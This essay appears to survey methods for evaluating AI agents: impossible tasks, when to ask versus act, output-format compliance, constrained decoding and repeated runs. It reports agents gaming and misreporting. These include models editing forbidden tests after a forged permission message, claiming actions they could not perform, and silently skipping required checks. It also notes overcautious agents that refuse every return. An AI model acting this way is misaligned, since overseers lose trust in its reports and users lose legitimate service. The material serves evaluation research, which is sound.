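An agent that faces an impossible task should stop and say why. *The Troy Moment* (Ivy Zhang, 2026) tests whether agents do this, using seven software repairs from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of tasks whose tests contradict their instructions. Each repair has a real bug and a test that no correct fix can pass. The agent was not allowed to edit the tests. It knew from the start that they were contradictory, so the experiment measures how agents respond to an impossible task, not whether they notice one.

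How Claude Fable 5.1 ended its runs depended largely on the wording of the prompt. With a strict prompt that put the tests out of bounds, it referred the problem to a human in all 7 runs with full access to the computer. With wording taken from the benchmark, which tells the agent to stop if it finds flawed tests, it did so in none of 7. It did not edit the tests under either prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol referred the problem in only 1 of 5 usable runs under the strict prompt. The samples are tiny, but they show that a tester has to decide in advance which endings count as correct.

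None of the three models edited a test in these basic runs. In another condition, Zhang added a forged message granting permission to change the tests. Sol then changed them in 2 of 7 runs when it had full access to the computer, and in none of 7 when it had only a narrow set of tools. Under the benchmark's wording, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a test in 1 of 5 runs and restored it on the next turn, so the violation appeared in the trajectory but not in the final files.

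Training on impossible tasks has not obviously solved the honesty problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, after OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, the company trained on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews, even though those reviews could have been completed.

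For the shoe return, the tester can pair the ordinary version with one in which the boots arrived 45 days ago and the agent should end by giving an explanation and no refund. An agent that refuses every return passes the 45-day version but fails the ordinary one.

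## Measuring when the agent asks instead of acting

An agent that lacks a fact it needs can do more than stop or guess. In the shop it has five choices, and each is right in some cases:

| Choice | Case in which it is right |
|---|---|
| Ask the customer | The order holds two pairs, and only the customer knows which one to return |
| Look the fact up | The customer wants to return "the $140 pair", and the order record lists the prices |
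| Act reversibly | The customer probably means the boots, and the agent can book a courier collection that is easy to cancel |
| Act irreversibly | The customer has named the boots and agreed to the refund |
| Abstain | The customer wants a larger size, and the agent has no tool for exchanges |

Abstention means declining to act because no available tool or information can meet the request.

The number of questions an agent asks is a poor target. Rewarding questions encourages the agent to ask "which pair?" when the order contains only one pair, and penalising them encourages it to guess. A tester should instead record how often the agent asks needed questions, how often it asks needless ones, and whether it acts on the answers. Deciding which questions are needed requires estimating the value of each one.

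### What a question is worth

Suppose the boots are the likelier pair, with probability 0.7. A right refund is worth 1, a wrong one costs $L$, and a question costs $a$ in the customer's time and patience. Leave aside, for this calculation, the shop's rule that the customer must say yes first. Then

$$\text{acting} = 0.7 - 0.3L, \qquad \text{asking} = 1 - a.$$

With $a = 0.4$, asking is worth 0.6. If $L = 0$, acting is worth 0.7, so the agent should refund the boots without asking. If $L = 3$, acting is worth −0.2, so it should ask. Asking and acting are worth the same when $L = 1/3$. The agent is equally unsure in both cases, so a rule such as "ask when less than 80% confident" would get one of them wrong.

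The value of asking also depends on the agent using the answer. If it does so with probability $u$ and otherwise refunds the boots regardless of the answer, the question adds $0.3u(1+L)$ and still subtracts $a$. With $L = 3$ and $a = 0.4$, asking is worthwhile only if $u$ is above one third.

The next table applies these numbers, with $L = 3$, to four agents that each handle 20 returns. Ten of the orders contain two pairs, and the other ten contain one.

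| Agent | Questions | Needed questions asked | Needless questions asked | Wrong refunds expected | Average value | Average value if questions were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Asks only about two pairs | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Asks only about two pairs, then ignores the answer | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

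The second and third agents ask the same questions and differ only in the refunds. Something similar happens with real models. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scores both the first decision (call a tool, ask for clarification or abstain) and the success of the follow-up. With Qwen3-8B, a method that adjusts the model's internal activations scored 42.0% on the first decision, compared with 40.5% for an ordinary prompt, but 16.25% on the follow-up, compared with 24.5% for the prompt. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask for clarification, recommends checking both whether the agent obtains useful information and whether it acts on it.

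### Letting the agent estimate the value

A real agent isn't told that the boots have a probability of 0.7. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system, REVOIR, that estimates such values before every decision:

1. A language model lists several things the user might want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
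2. It drafts questions, simulates the user's answer under each possibility, and scores what the agent would then do.
3. The agent asks only if the expected result, minus the cost of the question and answer, beats acting now.

On simulated cooking tasks where users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 51.5% of preferences for familiar types of user and 49.5% for new types. This was about as many as an agent that always asks, but REVOIR asked one eleventh as many questions. Adding example users to the prompt raised REVOIR's results to 58.8% and 56.0%, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask.

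Other systems choose questions by how much the answers would reduce uncertainty. This method can favour a question whose answer doesn't change what the agent does, such as the customer's reason for returning the boots. On ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that two such methods came close to REVOIR in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions with GPT-5.4-mini.

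Asking is also less valuable if the user can easily correct the agent afterwards. Suppose the agent prepares a refund for the boots, and having to change it to the running shoes lowers the value to the customer by 0.5. Acting is then worth 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, compared with 0.6 for asking. In a test that allowed corrections, only REVOIR reduced the combined number of questions and corrections. Giving a model more time to reason did not have this effect. Above a low reasoning setting, GPT-5.4-mini in an ordinary agent loop asked very few questions, and its answers improved only unevenly. All these results come from simulated users.

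### Calling, asking or admitting inability

BFCL's irrelevance tasks check only whether the model makes a call. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) also checks what the model does when it doesn't make one. It gives the model four choices: call a tool, ask a follow-up question, say that it can't help, or answer directly. Every question needs a tool, so a direct answer is always wrong.

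The test set has 3,652 questions. The right choice is a tool call for 1,295 of them, a follow-up question for 1,062, and an admission of inability for 1,295. A language model created the last two kinds by rewriting BFCL questions, either to drop a detail that the tool requires or to ask for something related that the tool can't provide. For example, a question might ask for grades when the tool only looks up student records.

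On a sample of 300 questions, GPT-4-Turbo made the right choice 64.3% of the time and GPT-4o 61.3%. On BFCL's irrelevance tasks, they scored 35.6% and 83.8% respectively. A model can therefore be better at avoiding irrelevant tools without being better at choosing what to do instead. Models from the Qwen and xLAM families often correctly avoided calling a tool, but then answered directly or asked for more information, and rarely admitted that they couldn't help. In the shop, such an agent would ask "which size would you like?" even though it had no tool for exchanges. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

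The training experiment is more useful, because it shows how easily a model becomes too cautious. Ross and colleagues compared three versions of an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Right choice on When2Call | Correct calls on BFCL | Calls made when no tool was on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool-calling examples | 49.1% | 62.2% | 19% |
| When2Call answers added as examples to imitate | 68.2% | 57.5% | 7.0% |
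| Preference training on pairs of right and wrong choices | 70.0% | 62.5% | 1.2% |

Adding the right answers as examples taught the model to hold back, but also led it to make fewer correct calls. With a 4-billion-parameter model, preference training reduced the loss in correct calls from 6.2 percentage points to 3.9.

When2Call ends at the choice, so it can't test whether the model uses the customer's reply.

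### Missing tools and ambiguous requests

In *CAR-bench*, Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026) tested whole conversations with a car's voice assistant that has 58 tools and 19 domain rules. The benchmark has 100 ordinary tasks, 90 impossible ones and 50 ambiguous ones. They made tasks impossible by removing a tool, one of its arguments or part of its result. The agent passes these tasks by admitting that it can't do what the user wants.

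In the ambiguous tasks, the agent has to resolve the ambiguity before acting. If the user wants a new route to Paris and the stored preferences include "always the fastest route", the agent should look up that preference. If no preference is stored, it should ask. The attempt fails if the agent asks a question it could have answered with its own tools, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything.

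Each cell below gives the share of tasks the model passed at least once in three attempts, then the share it passed all three times.

| Model | Ordinary | Impossible | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% / 80% | 71% / 48% | 68% / 46% |
| GPT-5 | 88% / 66% | 82% / 60% | 68% / 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% / 57% | 45% / 31% | 46% / 22% |

GPT-5 passed about two thirds of the ambiguous tasks at least once but only about a third every time. The set is small, so each task changes the pass rate by two percentage points. Kirmayr and colleagues traced about 90% of GPT-5's persistent failures on these tasks to premature action, meaning that it guessed or questioned the user before checking the information it had.

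The impossible tasks also produced two forms of dishonesty. In about 40% of the failures studied, GPT-4.1 claimed to have done something it couldn't do. GPT-5 more often didn't mention the problem, in about 70% of its failures. For example, it might open the sunroof without saying that it couldn't run the required weather check. Scoring abstention therefore requires checking that the agent said what it couldn't do. As with the 45-day return, it also requires pairing impossible tasks with matching possible ones.

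### Users who leave things out

In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 234 tasks. One version has a clear and cooperative user. In the other six, the user omits details, adds irrelevant ones, invents parameters, switches goals, sets contradictory conditions or becomes hostile. GPT-5.4 labelled 22.6% of a sample of 1,000 real chatbot conversations as containing such behaviour.

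The best of the 19 models tested, GPT-5.4, had an overall success rate of 37.3%. Difficult users explain only part of these low rates. Even with the ideal user, GPT-5.4 succeeded 44.0% of the time, and no model exceeded 44.9%. The most common fault was calling tools in the wrong order.

Missing details had the largest effect, cutting GPT-5.4's success to 24.8%, compared with 37.2% for hostility and 41.5% for switching goals. But the benchmark mainly tests how well a model infers what the user left out, so it is a doubtful measure of asking. Yang and colleagues wrote the user's turns in advance, required every detail to be inferable from the conversation, and count it as a weakness when a model stops to wait for clarification. An agent that sensibly asks "which pair?" may therefore fail, while one that guesses correctly passes.

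### Trying every action from the same point

An ordinary trajectory shows what happened after the agent asked, but not what would have happened if it had acted. To compare the two, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, saved 1,036 decision points from runs on ToolSandbox, the phone-assistant benchmark. For each legal kind of action (asking, searching, acting reversibly or acting irreversibly), they started from a fresh copy of the decision point, forced the agent to take that kind of action for one turn, and then let it finish the task unaided. This gave 3,115 scored outcomes from 82 families of related tasks.

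The utility of an outcome is

$$y = s - \lambda c - \eta r,$$

where $s$ is task success, $c$ is the cost of the interaction, and $r$ is 1 if the agent made a critical error, meaning an irreversible action without the required authorisation. Both weights, $\lambda$ and $\eta$, were 1 in the main experiments. For the shoe return, suppose asking leads to success at a cost of 0.4. Its utility is 1 − 0.4 − 0 = 0.6. Suppose an immediate refund costs only 0.1 and happens to pick the right pair, but without consent. Its utility is 1 − 0.1 − 1 = −0.1.

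The outcomes served to train a controller, SURE-Act, which chooses the kind of action while the agent itself stays unchanged. It predicts success, cost and critical errors for each option and combines them into a predicted utility $\hat{Q}$. Training reduces the errors in these three predictions, but what matters for the choice is the difference between the options. The researchers therefore added a ranking loss. If action $i$ did better than action $j$ at the same decision point by a gap $g = y_i - y_j$, the loss for that pair is

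$$\max\{0,\; g - (\hat{Q}_i - \hat{Q}_j)\}.$$

In the shoe example, the gap between asking and refunding is 0.7. If the controller predicts 0.5 for asking and 0.3 for refunding, the predicted gap is 0.2 and the loss is 0.5. The loss falls to zero once the predicted gap reaches 0.7.

The researchers tried each action only once from each decision point, so the labels are noisy. When they repeated the labelling, the best action changed at 345 of 725 points. With single trials, the ranking loss can also favour an action that wins more often over one that is better on average. For example, an action that beats another by 0.9 in 11% of cases and loses to it by 0.1 in the rest is better by 0.01 on average, but the loss ranks it lower. A question that rarely matters but occasionally prevents a serious mistake has this pattern.

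### What SURE-Act gained

Adding the ranking loss raised the average utility of the chosen actions by 0.0309, with a standard error of 0.0028 across repeated splits of the same 82 task families. In a separate comparison, the controller beat the best single fixed action by 0.0092, about 8% of the gain possible with perfect choices, but its advantage was zero on 89 new families.

In complete tasks, the controller lowered the overall score by 0.0707 when it stayed in charge throughout. The researchers therefore had it hand control back to the agent for good once it proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. With this rule, scores rose, on a scale from 0 to 1:

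| Tasks and agent | Gain over the plain agent (standard error) | 95% interval from resampling task families | Change in critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original families, Qwen3-8B | +0.0344 (0.0082) | −0.0189 to 0.0804 | +0.0220 |
| New families, Qwen3-4B | +0.0575 (0.0095) | −0.0063 to 0.1303 | +0.0115 |
| New families, Qwen3-8B | +0.0216 (0.0093) | −0.0211 to 0.0661 | +0.0037 |
| New families, Qwen3-14B | +0.0252 (0.0101) | No figure | No figure |

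The standard errors only measure variation between splits that reuse the same task families, so they make the gains look more certain than they are. The intervals better indicate whether the gains would extend to new kinds of task, and all three include zero. Critical errors also rose wherever the researchers reported them, so the controller did not make the agent safer.

SURE-Act also did not learn when to ask. It chose to ask at 0.36% of decisions. In each of 24 matched pairs of tasks, the same missing fact was available through a tool in one version and known only to the user in the other. SURE-Act preferred looking it up in both versions of every pair. A simple schedule that applied one fixed action about as often as SURE-Act intervened gained 0.0082, and the experiments did not establish that the learned choices did better. The method of trying every action looks more promising than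 this controller.

### Comparison with SAGE-Agent and Calibrate-Then-Act

SURE-Act has two close relatives, both from 2026:

| Method | What it estimates | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE-Agent | How uncertain each argument of a tool call is | It picks the most informative question, penalises repetition and stops when further questions are unnecessary |
| Calibrate-Then-Act | How likely the model's assumptions are to be right | It gives the model these probabilities and the costs, and lets it reason |
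| SURE-Act | Success, cost and critical errors for each kind of action | It takes the action with the highest predicted utility until it hands control back |

For the shoe return, SAGE-Agent would treat `item_id` as the uncertain argument and ask about it. Calibrate-Then-Act would give the agent a probability of 0.7 for the boots.

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) showed that giving a model probabilities can help it decide when to act. They used a puzzle in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The model can commit to a box or first open one to check it, which multiplies the prize by a known factor below 1. The best strategy is to commit once the most likely box has a probability above that factor. Qwen3-8B followed this strategy in 23% of cases without the probabilities and in 94% with them. The gains were smaller on more realistic tasks. For example, when the model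 could either search or answer from memory, the average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293. The experiments covered decisions about when to search or run a test, so they don't show that the method works for deciding when to ask a user a question.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues compared SURE-Act with one decision rule adapted from each of two other systems, SAGE-Agent and Calibrate-Then-Act, rather than with the full systems. SURE-Act scored 0.1506 higher than the SAGE-Agent rule (95% interval 0.0667 to 0.2433) and 0.1438 higher than the Calibrate-Then-Act rule (0.0583 to 0.2367). Both adapted rules overrode the agent at every decision, usually to ask a question, while SURE-Act overrode it at 19% of decisions. SURE-Act's own controller also did badly when it never handed control back to the agent. The comparison may therefore show little more than that constantly interrupting the agent lowers its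 score.

### Simulated users and real people

A simulated user normally answers every question immediately, and the agent is not penalised for asking. In the last column of the earlier table of four agents, which corresponds to this setup, an agent that always asks scores 1.00, the same as one that asks only when necessary. Training on that score therefore does not discourage needless questions.

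*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users gave more information up front than the people did, which leaves the agent less to ask about. They also objected less often when a conversation went wrong, and many rated the agents more favourably.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran τ-bench retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score won't correct the errors. Changing the model that played the user moved the success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular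 English.

A simulated user can also favour a particular agent. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) introduced such favouritism on purpose, and it changed the agents' scores and ranks. None of the four existing test suites for simulated users detected it.

Occasional mistakes by the simulated user lower scores more when the agent has to pass a task in every run. Kirmayr and colleagues read every failure in five GPT-5 runs of CAR-bench and found user errors in 2.8% of attempts at ambiguous tasks. Those errors alone lowered the share of ambiguous tasks passed in all five runs by 8 percentage points.

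A tester can make the simulation less favourable to asking by deducting $a$ for each question and by having some simulated customers answer vaguely, say they don't know, or leave after a second question. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives the agent a budget of interruptions for each task and adds human judgments of how burdensome its questions are, since two questions may require very different amounts of effort from the user. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, also records the effects of not asking. One user wanted a change to a text file, saw the agent start running installation commands, interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. The shop could estimate $a$ and $L$ from similar records, such as how many customers leave the chat after a question and how much staff time a wrong refund takes to fix.

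## Measuring compliance with output formats

An agent can decide correctly to refund the boots and still fail because it writes the call badly. Agents usually write a call's arguments in JSON, a text format of named fields inside braces. A refund call can fail at three levels:

| Requirement | Arguments the agent wrote | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| The call parses | `{"order_id": "A17", "item_id": "boots-2", "amount": 140` | The closing brace is missing, so software can't read it |
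| It fits the schema | `{"order_id": "A17", "item_id": "boots-2", "amount": "$140.00"}` | The schema requires a number, and this is text |
| Its content is right | `{"order_id": "A17", "item_id": "running-1", "amount": 90}` | The call runs and refunds the wrong pair |

A program can check the first two levels, parsing and schema fit, without any information about the task. Checking the third, correctness, requires an answer key or an outcome check. Suppose an agent writes 100 refund calls, of which 90 parse, 81 also fit the schema and 54 are also correct. The pass rates at the three levels, each out of the calls that reached that level, are 90%, 90% and 67%. Reporting only "54% correct" doesn't show at which level calls failed.

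The share of failures that involve malformed output differs a great deal between models. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 150 BFCL tasks ten times each on three models. Malformed output, which includes missing and cut-off calls, made up 30% of failures for Llama 3.1 8B, 7% for Llama 3.3 70B and under 1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Constrained decoding

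Developers can prevent most failures at the first two levels with constrained decoding, which blocks invalid text as the model generates output.

1. Software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next at each point. After `"amount":` the refund grammar allows only a number.
2. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
3. The software sets the probability of each invalid token to zero and rescales the rest.
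4. It picks one of the remaining tokens, updates its position in the grammar and returns to step 2 until the call is complete.

For a token $x$ following the text so far, the new probability is

$$p'(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbb{1}[x \text{ is valid}]}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,\mathbb{1}[y \text{ is valid}]}.$$

Suppose that after `"amount":` the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a quotation mark (the start of "$140.00"), 0.3 to 140 and 0.1 to 90. The grammar rules out the quotation mark, so the probability of 140 rises to 0.75 and that of 90 to 0.25. The call will now fit the schema, but there is a one in four chance that it will refund the wrong amount.

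Checking one token at a time can even create an error. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical case of a model about to write "89,000". If the grammar blocks the comma, the model may continue with zeros and write 890000.

An agent also needs to write ordinary text between tool calls. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that leaves the text unconstrained until the model writes a tag naming a tool. The engine then enforces that tool's grammar until the call ends.

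Constrained decoding requires time to prepare the grammar and check tokens. On schemas for function calls, Geng and colleagues measured 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints and 30.3 with an engine called Outlines, which also needed 3.5 seconds of preparation. Another engine, Guidance, took only 6.4 milliseconds per token because it fills in text that the schema requires, such as field names, without running the model.

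The time spent preparing grammars matters more when an agent's tools change from request to request. When Li, Dong and colleagues gave each of 100 requests a random selection of tools, no complete grammar recurred, so storing whole grammars for reuse didn't help. XGrammar-2, which reuses parts of grammars, prepared grammars in about 10 milliseconds, compared with over 1,000 for its predecessor. Whole function-calling runs took at most 6% longer than unconstrained runs.

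### Schemas that engines can't enforce

The guarantee holds only for the parts of a schema that the engine supports. JSONSchemaBench tests this with 9,558 real schemas in ten sets, from function signatures to software configuration files. Geng and colleagues ran six engines on eight of the sets, leaving out the easiest and the hardest. The table gives the share of schemas that the engine accepted and the output then matched.

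| Engine | Function signatures | Schemas with 10–30 fields | Schemas with 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 65% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 41% |
| Llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 7% | Under 1% |

The first five rows used a model with 1 billion parameters and the last two used the companies' own models, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's figures are low mostly because it refused schemas in advance. It accepted 30% of the schemas with 10 to 30 fields, and 97% of those it accepted gave valid output. For simple tool schemas like the shop's, even the best engine added only 6 percentage points.

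A second test used the official JSON Schema test suite, which sorts the language's features into 45 categories. Guidance passed every test in 13 categories, XGrammar and Llama.cpp in one each, and Outlines in none. Guidance rejected at least one schema in 25 categories but allowed forbidden output in only one, while XGrammar rejected schemas in three categories and allowed forbidden output in 38. If the shop's schema capped refunds at $500, a permissive engine might still allow a refund of $1,400, so the scaffold should still validate every call before running it.

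Some features are supported but slow. Outlines often needed 40 seconds to 10 minutes to handle limits on list length or fixed sets of allowed values. Length limits are slow to handle because a simple grammar needs a separate state for every possible count. Li, Dong and colleagues merged these states and cut average preparation time from 535 to 5 milliseconds.

The coverage figures date from early 2025, and the engines have changed since. Guidance's lead calls for some caution because the benchmark's code is published under the Guidance project. A successor, *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), adds the third level by scoring whether the values are accurate as well as whether the output fits the schema.

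### Does a required format harm reasoning?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, argued that models reason worse when asked to answer in a specific format. They compared free-text answers with answers in JSON and two similar formats. Scores on reasoning tasks generally fell, and fell further under stricter requirements. Scores on classification tasks sometimes rose. On school maths problems, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% when asked for JSON and 23.4% when the prompt also specified the fields.

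Some of these losses had simpler causes. When asked for the last letters of a list of names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always gave the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't help. Tam and colleagues also recorded parsing errors in 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers to the maths problems, which may account for part of its drop.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt criticised the prompts and the parser. His company, .txt, specialises in structured generation, so he had an interest in the result, but he published his code. One prompt for the letters task told the model that it "must use the tool" without describing a tool or any fields. A second language model extracted the final answer from free-text responses, which gave them an advantage. When Kurt rescored one set of recorded free-text responses, a strict text pattern gave 35%, the second model 57% and a more flexible pattern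 61%. He also reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and enforced structure scored 1 to 4 points higher than free text on all of them.

In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo (2024) reproduced Kurt's result for Llama but not for GPT-4o-mini. On a task about tracking swapped objects, GPT-4o-mini scored 95.1% in free text and 89.8% under an enforced schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, the gap widened, with scores of 92.7% and 65.9%. In 2025, Geng and colleagues found small gains from constraints on similar tasks, up to 3.7 points with Llama 3.1 8B.

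The 2026 experiments explain some of this disagreement. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. In six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy was about the same with it (55.7%) as without it (57.3%). The scorer tried to recover answers from invalid outputs, many of which would have failed in a real scaffold. In three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the request did not lower accuracy on average.

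In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) nevertheless found that JSON cut Haiku 4.5's score on hard maths problems from 88.7% to 52.5%. The schemas probably explain the difference. Lee and colleagues used two fields for their maths problems, the reasoning and the answer. Fan's much longer schema also required the known values, the approach and a check of each step, and many of Haiku's replies hit the length limit. The limit doesn't explain everything, because GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with a limit four times as high and no replies cut off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected.

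Fan's most relevant result for agents is that GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the hard problems in free text but 10% when it had to answer through a function call, because it wrote the arguments without reasoning first. If the shop keeps a 15% handling charge, the right refund for the boots is $119, and an agent forced to call `issue_refund` immediately has to produce that number without working it out.

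These results don't show that an ordinary agent loop makes a strong model worse. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling, where the format is part of the task. Fan also cites a causal study that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 cases. A format seems to do harm mainly when it displaces reasoning, and the harm is greatest for weaker models.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

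The simplest remedy is to put the reasoning field before the answer field. A model can also answer in free text and convert the answer to the required format in a second pass. In 72 comparisons on open models, Lee and colleagues found that this second pass significantly improved accuracy in 42 and worsened it in 2, while using roughly twice as many tokens. Letting the model think privately before giving a single formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11. In Fan's experiment, reasoning before formatting raised Haiku 4.5's score from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% in free text.

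*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) lets the model write freely until it produces a trigger, then enforces the grammar, all in one pass. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) has the model choose tools in ordinary language and reports better results than with structured calls.

### BFCL's format sensitivity test

BFCL's fourth version tests how sensitive a model is to prompt and output formats, but this test does not count toward the headline score, so a model that works well in only one format can still rank high. EvalScope's guide mentions the test but lists no tasks for it, so a tester who relies on the guide's task list will miss it.

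In separate experiments on BFCL tasks, Chen, Qian and colleagues made four harmless changes to the prompts, such as removing extra spaces or adding a reminder to use the tools. Average accuracy moved by at most 2 points. Their figures imply that 2 to 33 of 750 matched results (0.3% to 4.4%) changed between any two wordings. They describe the variation from rewording as 11 to 58 times that from rerunning, but this compares the spread of individual results with the spread of whole-run averages. A like-for-like comparison would show a much smaller gap.

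Changing the form of the call can matter more. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* compared JSON calls with calls written as program code. Code scored 1.6 points lower overall, but on requests needing several calls at once it averaged 71.4%, compared with 85.5% for JSON. Most of the gap on those requests came from three OpenAI models that encoded line breaks wrongly, a fault at the first level.

A scorer's format requirements can even reverse a result. In *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, Chen, Chen and Kong (2026) used a BFCL-style scorer that accepted a function's name only under the label "name", so a correct call labelled "function_name" failed. Adding instructions about the expected format seemed to raise Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 20.3 points. When they rescored the same outputs and accepted equivalent labels, the instructions had lowered accuracy by 9.0 points.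 The apparent gain came from the model using the label the scorer required.

BFCL can also run either with a provider's built-in tool calling or with calls written as plain text. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested both modes where possible and reported the better score, which gives models that support both two chances to score well.

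### Repairs and retries

A tester should report format failures separately from task failures and say what the scaffold does with a malformed call. *MultiVerse* (2026), a tool-use benchmark, sensibly reruns attempts that fail because of a server or container fault instead of scoring them, but counts unparseable calls as the agent's failures.

Retries can change how agents rank. Suppose agent A succeeds in 60% of attempts, writes a malformed call in 20% and does the wrong thing in 20%. Agent B never writes a malformed call and succeeds in 70%. If the scaffold restarts A after each malformed call, up to five attempts in all, A's success rate rises to about 0.6/0.8 = 75%, above B's 70%. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) found a similar scaffold that silently reran a whole task up to five times after any error and kept the last attempt.

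Repairs could have a similar effect on the three models that Chen, Qian and colleagues tested. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 71%, and 130 of its 1,500 attempts failed because of malformed output. A scaffold that turned all of these into correct calls would raise its score to about 80%, level with Gemini 3.5 Flash, though the real gain would be smaller. Resending the same request would hardly help, because Llama's result changed on only one of 150 tasks over ten runs at the most deterministic setting. The scaffold would have to fix the output itself or show the model the error.

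Showing the model the error is the fairer kind of retry, because the agent has to correct itself and the extra call appears in the trajectory. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds, agents recovered after about 90% of tool errors in one large sample. The scaffold also affects how many errors occur. The same Qwen model called nonexistent tools 69 times in 261 runs with the Goose scaffold, and never in 261 runs with OpenCode.

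For the shoe return, the tester can log whether each call parsed and matched the schema on the first try, what the scaffold changed, and whether the final refund was correct. Changing "$140.00" to 140 is a safe repair, but filling in a missing `item_id` is unsafe because the scaffold would be choosing which item to return.

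## Repeating runs and measuring reliability

A single run of the shoe return that ends in a correct refund shows only that the agent can do the task. The next run may go differently, because the model picks its words partly at random and the simulated user's replies vary. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories on a software repair benchmark, using three models and two scaffolds. When they counted only one run per task, the overall success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Even with random word choice turned off, the standard deviation stayed above 1.5 points. An improvement of 2 or 3 points measured from single runs may therefore be noise.

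Scores on individual tasks can vary much more. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that uses business web software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another.

### Pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, which τ-bench introduced, is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $\rho$, then

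$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-\rho)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \rho^k.$$

Pass@k suits tasks where somebody can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as writing a software patch that has tests. A shop can't issue several refunds and then choose the correct one, so it should use pass^k, which measures how often all k attempts succeed.

The tester doesn't know $\rho$, but can estimate both measures from $c$ successes in $n$ runs:

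$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The first formula gives the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. Suppose the agent passes the shoe return in 6 of 10 runs. Ten runs make 45 pairs. Both runs passed in 15 pairs, so pass^2 is 15/45, or 0.33. Both failed in 6 pairs, which leaves 39 with at least one pass, so pass@2 is 39/45, or 0.87. Ten runs also make 210 sets of four, and all four runs passed in 15 of them, so pass^4 is 15/210, or 0.07.

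The shortcut $(c/n)^k$, which gives 0.36 for pass^2 and 0.13 for pass^4, is too high on average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that it amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so one successful run can count several times. An agent with a 95% chance of success has a true pass^20 of 0.36, but the shortcut applied to 20 runs averages about 0.52. The exact formula doesn't have this bias, but it needs at least $k$ runs and gives zero whenever $c$ is below $k$, even though the agent might still be able to succeed $k$ times in a row.

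The tester should calculate the measure for each task and then average over tasks. Raising the overall success rate to the power k gives the wrong answer, as two agents that both average 60% show:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60% of tasks | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Has a 60% chance on every task | 0.60 | 0.017 | 0.999 |

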